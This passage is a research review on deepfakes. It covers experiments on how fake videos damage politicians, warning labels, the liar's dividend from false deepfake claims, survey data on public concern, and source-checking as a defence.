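Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed people fake evidence of a scandal involving an innocent politician. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, but text alone did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the damage. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported on another study in which fact checks helped but did not undo all the harm.

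These experiments probably overstate how well labels work in ordinary use. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning that filled the screen for at least five seconds had only a modest effect, and people may not notice the small labels that social networks use. The labels that the European Union and California now require should reduce the influence of fakes but will not eliminate it.

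### Uncertainty and the liar's dividend

In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published one of the first large experiments on deepfakes and trust. They showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. People who saw a version that did not reveal the trick were no more likely to be deceived than those who saw the full video, which explained it, but they were more often uncertain about what they had seen. People who were uncertain trusted news on social media less, so a deepfake could weaken trust even if it deceived few people.

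That uncertainty makes the liar's dividend possible. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* summarizes the main experiments on it, which Daniel Schiff and two colleagues ran on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of real scandals in which politicians had made offensive remarks. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. Others read an apology or a simple denial, or saw no response.

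Politicians' false claims that a scandal was fake reduced opposition when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when people had seen it on video. In one study of written reports, 44 percent of people who saw no response from the politician opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a claim that the story was false. In the first video study, such claims did not help the politician. In the second, almost two years later, they helped only when the politician accused opponents of spreading the fake, and not when the politician argued that nobody could know what was true anymore.

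The share of participants who had never heard of software for making fake videos fell from 22 to 8 percent between the two studies. Greater familiarity with deepfakes might explain why a denial had begun to work against video. But the second study also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, so the timing does not establish that familiarity was the cause.

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tried again with genuine videos of two American politicians slurring their words during speeches. In early 2024, they showed one of the videos to each of 182 people in Germany, who were unlikely to know the politicians. Those who read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. They were also more inclined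 to think someone had manipulated the video.

This result supports the idea that video no longer protects against false denials, but the study does not exactly repeat the American experiments. Grohmann and colleagues compared the false claim with an apology, which confirms the embarrassing story, rather than with silence. They attribute only about a sixth of the difference to people believing that the video was a deepfake. Much of the rest may be due to the harm done by apologizing.

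Outside experiments, people don't always believe a public figure who says a recording is fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that his opponents had used AI to fabricate a recording of him. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found less trust and more uncertainty in the public reaction to this claim than in the reaction to an actual deepfake. Many people replying on social media judged the claim by Ardol's reputation, and one wrote that he was not important enough for anyone to fake. These replies don't represent the whole public, but they show that people use what they know about a speaker as well as what they see and hear.

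Neither the American experiments nor the German one found that a single false claim reduced trust in the media. Repeated claims over several years could still have an effect that a short experiment cannot detect.

### What surveys have recorded

Surveys can track opinion for longer than experiments can, but their questions have rarely been specific enough to measure adaptation. The Reuters Institute, a research center at Oxford, surveys people in dozens of countries about news each year. The share concerned about what was real and fake online was 54 percent in 2018, 59 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025. In 2018, 44 percent said they trusted most news most of the time, compared with 40 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. The set of countries changed between surveys, and the questions were about news in general rather than images and videos.

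Public concern rose only slightly while image, voice and video generators became consumer products, and trust was flat after 2023. This counts against a sudden collapse of trust. It is weaker evidence about how well people judge media, because they could get better or worse at it while their concern stayed the same.

Many people have heard of deepfakes without being sure what they are. When the Pew Research Center gave Americans a multiple-choice quiz in 2023, 42 percent picked the right definition. A year later, Ofcom found that 43 percent of people in Britain aged 16 and over thought they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, but only 9 percent were confident that they could identify one. In a 2025 Pew survey, 53 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that they could tell whether something was AI-made. Their doubt may be realistic, given the results of the detection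 tests. Each survey covers a single moment, and respondents can't report fakes they didn't notice.

### Resignation, and checking the source

Years of exposure could also lead people to give up. Someone who keeps failing to tell real videos from fake ones may reasonably stop trying and believe whatever suits them, or nothing. In that case, gradual release would make people less careful just as generators became more dangerous. The experiments show how this might begin, since general warnings can create doubt without showing people which video to distrust. But the experiments were too short to show resignation, and the flat survey figures for trust do not suggest that it is widespread.

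One reply is that people should spend less effort looking for flaws and more checking where an item came from. This fits Habgood-Coote's argument that a recording has only ever been as reliable as the people who made and published it. Checking the source also helps when the picture contains no clue, because a viewer who cannot spot an LTX clip by eye can still ask who posted it first and whether any newspaper has confirmed it.

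Geissler and colleagues note, however, that searching for an image's origin takes time and concentration, and people have to do it again for every suspicious picture. They cite earlier research in which only 2 percent of participants examined images systematically without being told to, for example by zooming in. When the Reuters Institute asked people in 2025 how they would check something that looked false, the most common answer, at 38 percent, was a news source they trusted. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it, but following such a rule takes little time.

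Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI examine suspicious images and videos together. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of the forum, suggests that such groups may identify AI-generated media that individuals miss, though the words "For Now" in its title imply that this may not last. A group can include someone who recognizes the place or finds the original picture, while laboratory tests usually give one person an image and no way to look anything up. Those tests may therefore underestimate how well people do when they have time and help.

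If checking the source is the skill that matters, the case for early exposure is weaker. A teacher can explain how to trace a picture, or a bank can tell customers to call back, without anyone releasing a generator. Exposure might still motivate people to check, which is close to Altman's view that only a release gets attention. None of the experiments above tested whether people who had used or seen a generator later checked sources more often.

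No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the pace of a rollout, so there is no direct measurement of whether a gradual one leaves people better prepared than a sudden one. Researchers could imitate the difference without a company's help by showing one group generated videos that become more realistic every month for a year, showing a second group none until the end, and then testing both on videos from the newest generator. The test would need to include genuine videos and let participants look things up, so that researchers can see who checks. Most existing experiments last less than an hour, and even Guo and colleagues followed people for only five months, while OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 took nine months.
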